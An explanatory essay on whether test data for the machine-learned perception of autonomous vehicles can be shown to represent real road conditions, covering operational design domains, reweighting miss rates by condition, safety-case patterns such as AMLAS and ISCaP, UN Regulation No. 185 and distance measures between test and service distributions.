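# Can Test Data Be Shown to Represent the Road? Safety Arguments for Machine-Learned Perception in Autonomous Vehicles

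## Why must test data resemble the road?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, at least on some roads and in some weather, without a person watching the traffic. Before it goes into service, its developer tests it and argues from the results that it will be safe enough. Much of the argument concerns the perception component, the software that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. Regulators and the public want to know how often this component will miss a pedestrian in service. Its miss rate in tests is a guide to that only if the tests resemble the traffic, light and weather the car will meet.

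### From sensor signal to object list

A camera produces a grid of numbers for each image, a lidar a cloud of measured points, and a radar a set of echoes. Perception software, usually built around neural networks, turns this data into a list of objects, each with a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), position, size and speed. It also tracks the objects over time and combines data from the different sensors. Planning software then uses this list to determine where to steer and when to brake.

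The list can be wrong in several ways. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) groups these errors by what they concern. The component may miss a road user or report one that does not exist. It may also misclassify a real one, such as by labelling a pedestrian a cyclist, or underestimate its speed. All of these are misperceptions, meaning outputs that differ from what is there.

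A neural network that recognises pedestrians is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match as many of the answers as possible. The examples take the place of a written specification because, as Hoss and colleagues note, rules can only partly define what a pedestrian is.

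A failed test means something different for a neural network than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a failure leads the programmer to a faulty instruction, and correcting it removes the failure. A network has no such instruction. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that a single failure does not show a network to be defective, because some counterexample probably always exists and a user may well be satisfied with one error in 10,000 cases. Developers respond to failures by adding similar examples to the training data and training again. But retraining can shift any of the parameters, and the new network will have errors of its own, possibly in cases that the old one handled well. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at Bosch, reach a similar conclusion in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.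 Since people cannot follow how a network derives its output, they evaluate it mostly through statistical tests of a black box. These tests produce an error rate, which holds for a particular population of cases.

### What a test campaign consists of

Most of the counting happens on recordings. The developer sends out cars with all the sensors, stores the raw signals, and pays people to mark every road user in them, generally with the help of software. Engineers then replay the recordings through the perception component and compare its list with the labels. A labelled pedestrian without a matching detection is a miss, so the engineers need a rule for what counts as a match. In one of the public benchmarks that Hoss and colleagues review, a detection matches if its centre lies within two metres of the labelled object. In another, the overlap of the detected and labelled boxes must make up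 at least half of the area or volume they cover together.

Replay lets engineers run every new version of the software on the same recorded drives. But if a parked van hid a child from the car's sensors, the people who label the recording are unlikely to see the child either, so some teams also film the traffic from drones or fit other road users with precise satellite positioning. The test recordings must also be kept separate from the training recordings, or the score will partly measure how well the software remembers its training data. A random split can put neighbouring frames of one drive, which are almost identical, in different sets. Abrecht and colleagues cite the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, which keeps all the images of a city in the same set.

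Recordings contain only what happened to occur. On a closed track, staff can stage rare events, such as a dummy stepping out between parked cars, but each scene takes a good deal of effort, and artificial rain may not affect a sensor as real rain does. Simulation produces variations with little effort, but the ways real sensors interact with surfaces and weather are hard to replicate on a computer. In supervised road driving, a prototype drives in real traffic with a person ready to take over. According to UN News (2026), the United Nations regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials together. None of these methods by itself produces a sample of future service, because the developer chooses the routes, seasons, hours and staged events, and each choice changes the mix of conditions in which misses are counted.

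### The conditions a car is built for and the conditions it meets

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the developer has designed the vehicle to drive itself. A draft international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), groups these conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, data connections) and moving elements such as other traffic. An ODD can set precise limits, such as rain of no more than 2.5 millimetres an hour, or a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the wet.

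BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain (TOD) as the real-world conditions that the system may experience during its deployment. These may lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a developer can exclude snow from the ODD of a vehicle deployed in a city where it snows. ISO's draft acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in a TOD.

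A statistical argument also requires information about how often each condition occurs. In ordinary software, this is called the operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defined as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In the paper's test procedure, testers choose cases in proportion to the profile, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate has fallen to the target at the desired level of confidence. If they draw the cases strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. Musa and Ackerman had telephone exchanges and cash machines in mind, whose inputs an operator can log. The inputs of a perception component are whole street scenes, and a service that has not begun has no log of them. That may be part of why the method was slow to reach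 learned software. The literature review in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) found only two recent works that explicitly took the operational profile into account when testing such software.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides such a case into a claim, an argument, evidence and a context. A test result, such as "the detector missed 195 of 100,000 pedestrians", is evidence for a claim about a fleet in a particular city over the coming years. To connect the two, the argument needs the premise that the 100,000 test encounters represent the encounters the fleet will have in that city.

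### Three aims for one test set

Representativeness is how closely the distribution of conditions in the tests matches the distribution in service. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the idea to collections of scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic that engineers describe by road, weather, light and the movements of road users. *SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing coverage, defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the ODD. Coverage does not depend on frequency, so one example of a foggy roundabout counts as covering that condition whether fog is common or rare. The same distinction exists in aviation, where Europe's regulator EASA expects applicants to demonstrate both properties, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design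 in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

A tester may also do stress testing, which means looking specifically for failures, using cases such as half-hidden pedestrians, low sun and dark clothing on unlit roads. Software engineers have long separated this from tests that mirror use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), using terms from earlier work, calls testing to find as many faults as possible "debug testing" and testing that concentrates on the faults users will meet "operational testing".

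Since labelling is expensive, the three aims compete for the same budget. Suppose that fog makes up 0.2% of a car's service. A test set of 10,000 scenarios that mirrors service then has about 20 in fog, too few to cover fog at night, on a motorway and near a school, and far too few to learn where the detector fails. Adding more fog improves coverage and supplies hard cases, but the average result over the whole set then no longer describes performance in service. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy; another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Although both testers worked correctly, neither reported the figure a customer in Germany would need, which is 90.7% with the proportions of cats and dogs actually found there.

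A test set that closely mirrors the road has drawbacks too. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) point out in *DeepSample* that when a network is accurate, most of the labelling effort goes into inputs it already gets right. A good average can also hide poor performance in a small group of difficult cases, and Abrecht and colleagues add that an ordinary average gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one just in front of the car. However, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore the operational profile may spend their effort on failures that hardly ever occur in service. A safety case needs something from each of the three aims, so it needs a way to estimate the failure rate in service from a test set that does not mirror service.

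### Reweighting by day and night

The simplest way is to weight the results. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of the pedestrians it encounters by day and 2% at night. The test set holds 100,000 encounters, 5% of them at night, but in service 30% of encounters will be at night.

| | Encounters in test | Misses | Share of test | Share of service | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
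| Day | 95,000 | 95 | 95% | 70% | 0.737 | 70 |
| Night | 5,000 | 100 | 5% | 30% | 6 | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 195 | 100% | 100% | | 670 |

The raw result is 195 misses in 100,000, or 0.195%. The rate in service will be 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%, more than three times as high, although the detector is the same and the test count is correct. The developer calculates the service rate from the test by weighting each miss by its condition's share of service divided by that condition's share of the test. Night encounters are six times as common in service as in the test, so each night miss counts six times.

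Reweighting also removes much of the harm of oversampling. A test set that is half night gives a raw rate of 1.05%, which is too high, but weighting brings it back to 0.67%, and that estimate now rests on 50,000 night encounters instead of 5,000. Guerriero and colleagues apply the same principle to single inputs. From a large unlabelled pool of inputs from operation, they select those that look likely to fail (for example because the network reports low confidence) and divide each result by the probability with which they selected it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of all *z*/*π*, divided by *nN*, where *N* is the size of the pool, *n* is the number of tests, *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the selection probability. On average this gives the true rate for the pool. It works less well where the network is wrong but reports high confidence, because such an input is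 unlikely to be selected and gets a very large weight if it is. The pool itself must also come from the intended service.

Weighting requires knowing how often each condition occurs, measured in the right unit. The 30% in the example is the share of pedestrian encounters that happen at night. The share of hours or kilometres driven at night cannot replace it, because a car may meet few pedestrians on empty roads after midnight, or many outside bars. If the true share of encounters were 40%, the miss rate would be 0.86%.

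The test set must also include plenty of night data. With only 2,000 test encounters, 100 of them at night, the expected number of night misses is two, and there is a 13% chance of seeing none. The weighted estimate would then be near 0.07%, about a tenth of the true rate. Each night miss that did occur would raise the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. No weighting scheme can correct for a condition with no tests, because there is no measured miss rate to weight.

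The hardest requirement to meet is that night driving in the tests resemble night driving in service. Suppose the 2% failure rate at night is an average of 1% on lit streets and 4% on unlit ones, with two thirds of the night tests on lit streets. If only one third of night driving in service is on lit streets, the night rate is 3% and the overall rate 0.97%, and weighting the results by day and night will not reveal this. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each category. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing them as finely as the tester can manage, because in experiments even a rough model of the frequencies did better than tests that combined conditions without regard to frequency. This seems right as practical advice, but the safety case must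 still assume that the failure rate is uniform within each category, which the test results alone cannot fully check.

### Matching the scene and matching the signal

People describe a scene in words such as "night", but the network receives pixel values. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of scenes as people describe them (rain, night, urban, three cyclists) from the distribution of sensor data that reach the network. Test data can fail to match service conditions in either one. Electric scooters, for example, changed the scenes. Older datasets often lack them, and a detector trained on such data will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A new camera model, a different brightness correction, an ageing sensor or the use of synthetic images changes the sensor data, even when the described scenes occur in the same proportions.

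ODDs, operational profiles and most weighting schemes use scene descriptions because people can list and count them, whereas the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and then recording under varied conditions in the real world, so that details nobody thought to specify enter the data at random. Test tracks and synthetic images provide less of this random variation. Scene labels also don't guarantee that the calculation above is valid. If the 5,000 night encounters were recorded with last year's camera and the fleet now carries a new one, the calculation multiplies the old camera's misses by six.

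## How does a safety case argue that its test data are representative?

The calculation with day and night weights works only if the night encounters in the test resemble those in service. The test count cannot show this, so the developer has to argue it separately. Several industry standards and, since June 2026, two United Nations texts call for a safety case, where this argument belongs, but some are more explicit about the argument than others.

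### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a working camera and correctly running software fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun. It requires developers to search for the conditions that trigger such failures and to set their own validation targets, such as a test distance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and is more explicit about data. It lists representativeness among the dataset properties that matter for safety, along with others such as completeness, accuracy and independence from other datasets. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that also covers the data behind any machine learning, and for an independent assessment of that case. None of the three standards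 sets a numerical threshold for how closely test data must match the conditions vehicles meet in service.

The United Nations texts carry more legal weight. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose whether to turn into national law. The vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists UN Regulation No. 185 as covering cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Both texts require the manufacturer to show, with evidence set out in a safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated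 assessor reviews the safety case. Simulation tools used for this evidence must meet separate credibility criteria.

In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the passages of Regulation No. 185 on test data. The manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case, and whether the tests are suitable "in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance".

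The quoted passages require evidence of coverage, so a manufacturer could satisfy them by testing fog, darkness and roundabouts thoroughly, even in proportions unlike those of any city. But the regulation also requires a comparison with a careful human driver, which depends on how often each kind of danger occurs, because that affects any driver's overall safety record. To argue from coverage to that comparison, the manufacturer has to supply the frequencies itself.

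Neither UN text sets a numerical threshold for representativeness. Regulation No. 185 leaves the metrics and targets to the manufacturer, and the draft of the Global Technical Regulation avoided "a single, bright-line performance metric", in the words of the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Two groups with opposite interests complained about this when the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for views on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which speaks for the car industry, supported the text but saw a risk of endless testing "with no defined threshold for completion". It wants measurable acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It wants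 independent experts to check each safety case, because it fears the cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Officials are still working out what "reasonable coverage" means. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that assessors judge it by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. In a footnote to the proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the Commission acknowledged that none of these criteria alone can robustly document coverage. A second Commission proposal, also in GlobalAutoRegs, removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size in tests of the fallback response, and instead encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios. The fallback response is the manoeuvre that brings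 the vehicle to safety when it cannot carry on. The UN forum may adopt the finished guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), two months after Regulation No. 185 takes effect.

### From a safety requirement to a test result

Because no rule prescribes the form of the argument, researchers have published patterns that developers can fill in for their own systems. Most use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence through reasoning steps. One widely cited method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York released in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole system to the deployment of the trained model, and provides an argument pattern for each.

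The argument starts with a requirement on the vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an example that Gauerhof and colleagues worked out in 2020 for a detector for pedestrians at crossings. In the example, the vehicle must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The engineers derived several requirements for the detector from this, including that it locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

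The safety case then sets requirements on the data. The crossing study, for example, requires that the samples include a "sufficient range of environmental factors" within the ODD. AMLAS and the pattern that Picardi and colleagues published in 2020 both sort such requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data come from the kind of use the developer intends, so pictures of American motorways add little to a case about crossings in Munich. Complete data cover the ODD, accurate data carry correct labels, and balanced data contain enough of each class and condition. Representativeness is not on this list, and balance can work against it. A set with equal numbers of pedestrians by day and by night is balanced, but the raw miss rate measured on it is not the rate the fleet would have on the road.

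The team then collects and labels the data, and must produce evidence that the data meet the requirements. Under AMLAS, the team records how and why it gathered and processed the data as it did, and checks the finished datasets against each requirement. For completeness, the evidence might be a table of how many pedestrians appear in each combination of light, weather and distance. For accuracy, it might be the rate at which a second group of labellers disagrees with the first.

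Besides keeping training and test recordings apart, AMLAS reserves a verification set that the developers do not see, so that they cannot adjust the network until it does well on those particular images. This separation does not protect against a bias that all the sets share. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, warn that a test set is likely to contain biases similar to those of the training data. For example, if one team records every set with the same cars in the same city over one summer, even a strictly separate verification set can lack images of people in winter coats.

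### Why should anyone believe the result?

The last step is the test, which yields a miss rate that the developer compares with the limit in the requirement. A reader can accept the calculation and still doubt that the result predicts performance on the road. Burton and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York therefore separate two arguments. The main argument leads from the test result to the claim that the component performs safely. A confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting a particular step in the main argument.

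The safety case includes confidence arguments at six points. The developer must justify the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) and the component's connections to the rest of the vehicle, and must show that the performance targets are strict enough to keep the whole system safe. Two more arguments justify the training process and the training data. The last two must show that the test data are sufficient and that the test results support the claim.

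Burton and colleagues write the step from test to claim as an implication. Let *s* be the test set and *E*(*s*) the measured result, such as the proportion of tests passed. Let *T* be the target for that result, *ρ* the probability that the component behaves as required on inputs from its actual domain, and *P* the probability that the safety case needs. The step is then

*E*(*s*) > *T* ⇒ *ρ* > *P*.

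It applies only to inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions about the surroundings. The developer needs facts about *s* that make the implication reasonable, because logic alone does not guarantee it.

The paper names four claims that would strengthen the argument. The first is that the test set can expose the faults that would break the requirement. The second is that it represents the input domain. The third is that the measured quantity rises and falls with the performance the safety case needs. The fourth is that the result extends to the whole domain, even where nobody yet knows what might trigger a failure. Burton and colleagues assess ordinary test datasets against these claims and find weaknesses under each. A dataset can show overall performance and miss a systematic fault. The equipment that recorded it may differ from the equipment in the target vehicle. A dataset that reproduces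 the distribution of features in service may, for that reason, contain too few of the rare cases that matter most. Its size also limits how low a failure rate the developer can claim. The second claim is hard to establish, and establishing it does not show the first or the fourth.

### A published case: pedestrians who are partly hidden

The same paper applies the pattern to a pedestrian detector. The detector must keep its missed and false detections per frame and its position error within set limits, and it must detect a person when a certain percentage of them is hidden. The case is a demonstration, so it uses letters in place of most numbers. Burton and colleagues concentrate on partly hidden pedestrians, assuming that street furniture or prams will sometimes block part of a person from the camera.

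A typical data claim for this requirement is that the test set contains both hidden and fully visible pedestrians, and the usual evidence is the proportion of tests passed on that set. The evidence supports the claim only if the hidden pedestrians in the set resemble those the vehicle will meet on the road in the ways that affect the detector. The percentage of the body that is hidden may not be an adequate measure of that resemblance.

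The researchers trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a public collection of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. They looked for feature maps (internal channels that each respond to certain patterns in the image) that react to the lower part of the body. Then they masked the lower half of every pedestrian that the network had detected in 383 test images from Munich. The ten channels they report were active in 80 to 85% of cases before masking and in 5 to 25% afterwards, so the network had evidently learned features specific to legs.

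Two test sets could contain the same share of half-hidden pedestrians, one with people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars and the other with people whose heads and shoulders are behind branches. The sets would match on a checklist, but they may produce very different miss rates for a network that relies on legs. The experiment measured internal activity rather than misses, so it does not establish how large the difference would be. But it gives the developer a reason to doubt the category "partly hidden" and to label which parts of the body are visible. Burton and colleagues point out that a count of missed and false detections would not have revealed this.

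### Turning the match into a number

The patterns so far end with a claim about the detector. A safety case also has to explain what the detector's errors mean for crashes, and Salay and colleagues found that earlier work did not explain this. They cite a template by Bloomfield and colleagues with one sample claim that there are at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument connecting the two figures. Salay and colleagues designed their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), to supply one.

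ISCaP begins with an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among hazardous patterns. A pattern pairs a driving situation with a sequence of misperceptions that could cause a crash in it, such as waiting to turn left while the detector repeatedly misses an oncoming car. For each pattern, the bound is a product:

crash bound = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

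Exposure is how often the situation arises, the misperception rate is how often the dangerous sequence occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often a crash follows. The developer adds up the bounds for all patterns, then adds a residual for crashes that no pattern covers.

Misperceptions depend heavily on conditions such as rain, darkness or the colour of a car, so ISCaP splits the middle factor further:

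misperception rate = sum over all conditions of (rate in the condition × share of the condition).

The safety argument weights each condition's error rate by that condition's share, as in the day and night example, so a mistake in either number changes the crash bound.

Salay and colleagues analyse one pattern, in which a car has stopped ahead and the vehicle must brake. The detector, PointPillars, finds objects in lidar data and processes ten frames a second. The test frames come from KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe on clear summer days. The researchers calculated from physics and simulation that at 40 km/h, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision. The tracking software keeps a car on its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a dangerous interruption requires at least 14 missed frames. An approach to a stopped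 car lasts at most 55 frames. The researchers separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on probability of 14 or more misses in an approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
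| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to misperception rate | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The two contributions add up to about 0.0001. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, so the exposure is 0.0022 per frame. They also assume that every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash. The resulting bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or roughly one crash in 126 hours of driving at ten frames a second, which would be useless as a safety target. Because several of the assumptions are pessimistic, this is an upper limit and not a forecast, but it shows that a careful calculation on a public dataset is still far from demonstrating the rates a fleet would need.

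Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the misperception rate, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. This is because the test data included only 67 crowded frames, which puts the confidence bound far above the measured rate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate of 4.5%, the probability of 14 misses would fall from about 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. A developer can use these results to see where more test data would help most.

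The share of crowded scenes matters just as much. If the fleet operates in a city centre where 30% of scenes are crowded, instead of the 3.5% in KITTI, the misperception rate rises about sixfold with the same detector and test results, and the ceiling on the crash rate becomes one crash in 20 hours. The calculation expresses representativeness as a number, the share of crowded scenes, so an assessor can ask where that number came from.

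In the published example, Salay and colleagues define the ODD as the conditions in the KITTI dataset and take each condition's share from its test frames, so the test data match service conditions by definition. For a real deployment, they suggest outside sources, such as weather bureaus for rain and visibility or sales statistics for the shapes and colours of cars, and note that the figures will vary with geography. Such sources seldom provide exactly what the formula needs, which is the share of a condition within the dangerous situation, and the condition and the situation can be linked. Rain, for instance, is more common when the road is slippery than in driving as a whole, so a weather bureau's average would understate its share for a pattern that involves slippery roads.

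The argument relies heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that the test frames for each condition are a representative sample of that condition. ISCaP does not argue for this and leaves it to the detector's separate safety case, so the developer again needs the confidence arguments of Burton and Picardi. The second is that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues admit that this fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In an extreme case, the 5.2% miss rate would come entirely from 5.2% of cars that the detector never finds. The probability of 14 misses would then be about 5%, some 4,500 times the bound in the table for ordinary scenes. The frequency of unusual cars in service would matter far more than the average miss rate, but the example's two conditions do not include it.

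### Do the chosen attributes matter to the network?

All these arguments compare test data with service conditions using attributes that engineers chose, such as light, weather, crowding and how much of a body is hidden. If other properties cause the network's errors, a test set can match service conditions on every listed attribute and still give the wrong miss rate. Both published examples give this concern some support. Burton and colleagues found a dependence on legs that a label for partly hidden pedestrians would not record. Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes because they expected more misses there, but they measured fewer. With only 67 crowded frames, this result may be due to chance, but the test data did not support their choice of crowding, the only attribute they used.

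Defenders of the approach reply that engineers don't have to guess. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, a method that adapts hazard analysis from industrial plants to computer vision. Analysts model each stage of the vision process and apply a fixed set of guide words to find ways something could interfere with it. They then keep those that can occur in the ODD. Burton and colleagues would add experiments like theirs, which start from the network and can reveal attributes that no one thought to list. Developers can repeat the analysis and the experiments, dividing the conditions more finely each time.

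A longer list that has been tested against the network's behaviour is better evidence than a short, untested one. However, neither method can establish that the list is complete, and each retraining may change which attributes matter. Salay and colleagues count it as an advantage that their argument keeps its structure when a developer retrains or replaces the detector, because only the error rates need recalculating. That holds for the driving situations, which do not depend on the detector. It is less convincing for the perception conditions, because a new network may rely on heads where the old one relied on legs. The safest course is to choose the conditions again for each major version, although this brings back some of the work that the fixed structure was meant to avoid.

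### Does a careful process show a match?

Much of the evidence in a typical safety case concerns how people worked, such as records of data collection, labelling instructions, reviews, staff qualifications and the separation of teams. Salay and colleagues cite the safety case framework of Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, in which even the most detailed claims are of the kind "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes a similar complaint about the UN template, arguing that regulating processes "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but its point also applies to data. A team could follow and document every AMLAS step using data collected in Karlsruhe in July, and the dataset might still not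 represent driving conditions in Oslo in January.

One reply is that although process evidence cannot prove a match, it can rule out many known causes of a mismatch, such as careless labels, leaked test images or a forgotten part of the ODD. AMLAS also requires the team to check the finished data, not only describe how it collected them. Another reply is that software and operating areas change, so a single comparison between test and service soon goes out of date. Consumer Reports makes this argument for the draft UN rules, which require a safety management system for the whole organisation as well as a safety case for each feature. In its view, only structured processes can keep safety claims valid through updates and expansions.

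Both replies are sound, but neither makes process evidence into evidence that the test data match the conditions where the vehicle will drive. The developer's records describe only the test data. The comparison also needs data from the place of deployment, such as traffic counts, weather records or recordings made there. A safety case without such data is incomplete, however thoroughly it documents its data collection.

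Outside assessors can help with part of the problem. In April 2026 SAE, the engineers' standards body, proposed letting assessors under the UN rules identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they could also call for variations in starting conditions, parameter ranges or surroundings to verify that the evidence is representative. If a detector does well on the manufacturer's crossings and poorly on slightly altered ones, the original set was too narrow. Such a check would have a fair chance of finding both gaps in coverage and attributes that nobody had listed. It would not reveal that 30% of the scenes in a city centre are crowded when the safety case assumes 3.5%, because extra scenarios don't measure how often each kind occurs.

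## Can the match between test data and the road be measured?

An assessor who doubts a figure such as "3.5% of scenes are crowded" has to compare it with conditions where the cars will drive. Most published methods make this comparison in much the same way. Engineers choose attributes such as light, weather and road type, and divide each into a few levels. Every combination of levels is a category, for example a wet motorway at night. The engineers count the share of test scenarios in each category, estimate the category's share of driving in service, and combine the differences into a single number called a distance. The distance is easy to calculate, but the shares in service are much harder to obtain, and the result depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the conditions.

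### A distance between two sets of shares

Suppose a developer divides driving by light and road surface, and finds these shares:

| | Share of tests | Share of service | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Day, wet | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Night, dry | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Night, wet | 20% | 10% | +10 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. If *π*ₖ is the share of category *k* in the tests and *θ*ₖ its share in service, then

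*D*(TV) = ½ Σ |*π*ₖ − *θ*ₖ|.

In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if tests and service had no category in common. Here, the developer would have to replace 20% of the test scenarios with scenarios from other categories to match service. For any group of categories, the share of tests differs from the share of service by at most 20 percentage points. Dry days and wet nights together differ by the full 20 points, making up 80% of the tests and 60% of service.

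The comparison has to use combinations of attributes, because comparing one attribute at a time would miss this mismatch. Daytime accounts for 70% of both columns and wet roads for 30% of both, so each single-attribute comparison gives a distance of zero, even though wet nights are twice as common in the tests as in service.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, compares each set of shares with the average of the two, *m*ₖ = ½(*π*ₖ + *θ*ₖ):

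*D*(JS) = ½ Σ *π*ₖ log(*π*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *θ*ₖ log(*θ*ₖ/*m*ₖ).

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 0.693. Because the formula uses ratios, a rise from 1% to 2% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%, whereas total variation treats them alike. The averaging also keeps the result finite, while a direct Kullback–Leibler comparison of service with tests becomes infinite if the tests lack any category that occurs in service. Total variation is easier to explain to an assessor, since 0.028 has no equally simple meaning.

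### Which roads, and counted how?

Developers can fill in the test column from their own recordings. *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data* (Hiller, 2024), a doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University, combines public sources to fill in the service column. Its method extends the framework in *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein, 2022). Hiller takes road attributes from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and weather from the German weather service, and matches both to traffic volumes and accident records. Hiller then locates each recorded test drive on the map and looks up the weather, which gives the drives the same attributes. Comparing the two columns shows which values or combinations, such as rain on a two-lane motorway with a limit of 100 km/h, appear too often or too rarely in the test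 data. An optimisation then calculates how many more kilometres the developer would have to record to balance the dataset.

Hiller's sources allow several definitions of "the road". If the reference is the road network, a quiet mountain pass counts as much as a busy street of the same length. If it is traffic volume, the pass hardly counts at all, and if it is accidents, the pass may count heavily. Traffic volume is the closest fit for a claim about the failure rate in service. Accident records are more useful for choosing stress tests, because they give extra weight to places where accidents have already happened.

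The choice of what to compare test data with can change the result several times over. Langner (2025), *Global-optimale, datengetriebene Applikation längs- und querführender Fahrfunktionen*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology thesis on tuning driver-assistance functions on test drives, describes a German test dataset with about 60% of its distance on motorways. Motorways make up only 5.7% of Germany's network of roads between towns (13,155 of 229,601 kilometres), so the total variation distance between the dataset and the network is at least 0.54. Langner also compares the dataset with the distances people drove in 2005. The motorway share of that mileage was 10.9 percentage points lower than in the test data, the share of federal roads 13 points higher and that of district roads 4.4 points higher. State roads, the only other class, must account for the remainder, which gives a total variation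 distance of about 0.17.

The test drives are the same in both comparisons, but one distance is three times the other. Neither reference would suit a robotaxi, because the four road classes leave out ordinary town streets. Langner also used old mileage figures, from 2005, because German traffic counts since 2010 cover only motorways and federal roads.

Maps and traffic counts also provide little information about how road users behave. Langner rates maps as the best source for the fixed surroundings and recordings from customers' cars as the best for moving traffic. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) uses such data from production vehicles to model driving scenarios. A manufacturer with a large fleet can learn a great deal this way, but its customers choose their own routes and hours, which may differ from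 those of a driverless service. A German project, *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen* ("Concept for Statistically Representative Traffic Observations"), instead set out to plan traffic observation like a statistical survey, so that the data could help in assessing automated driving.

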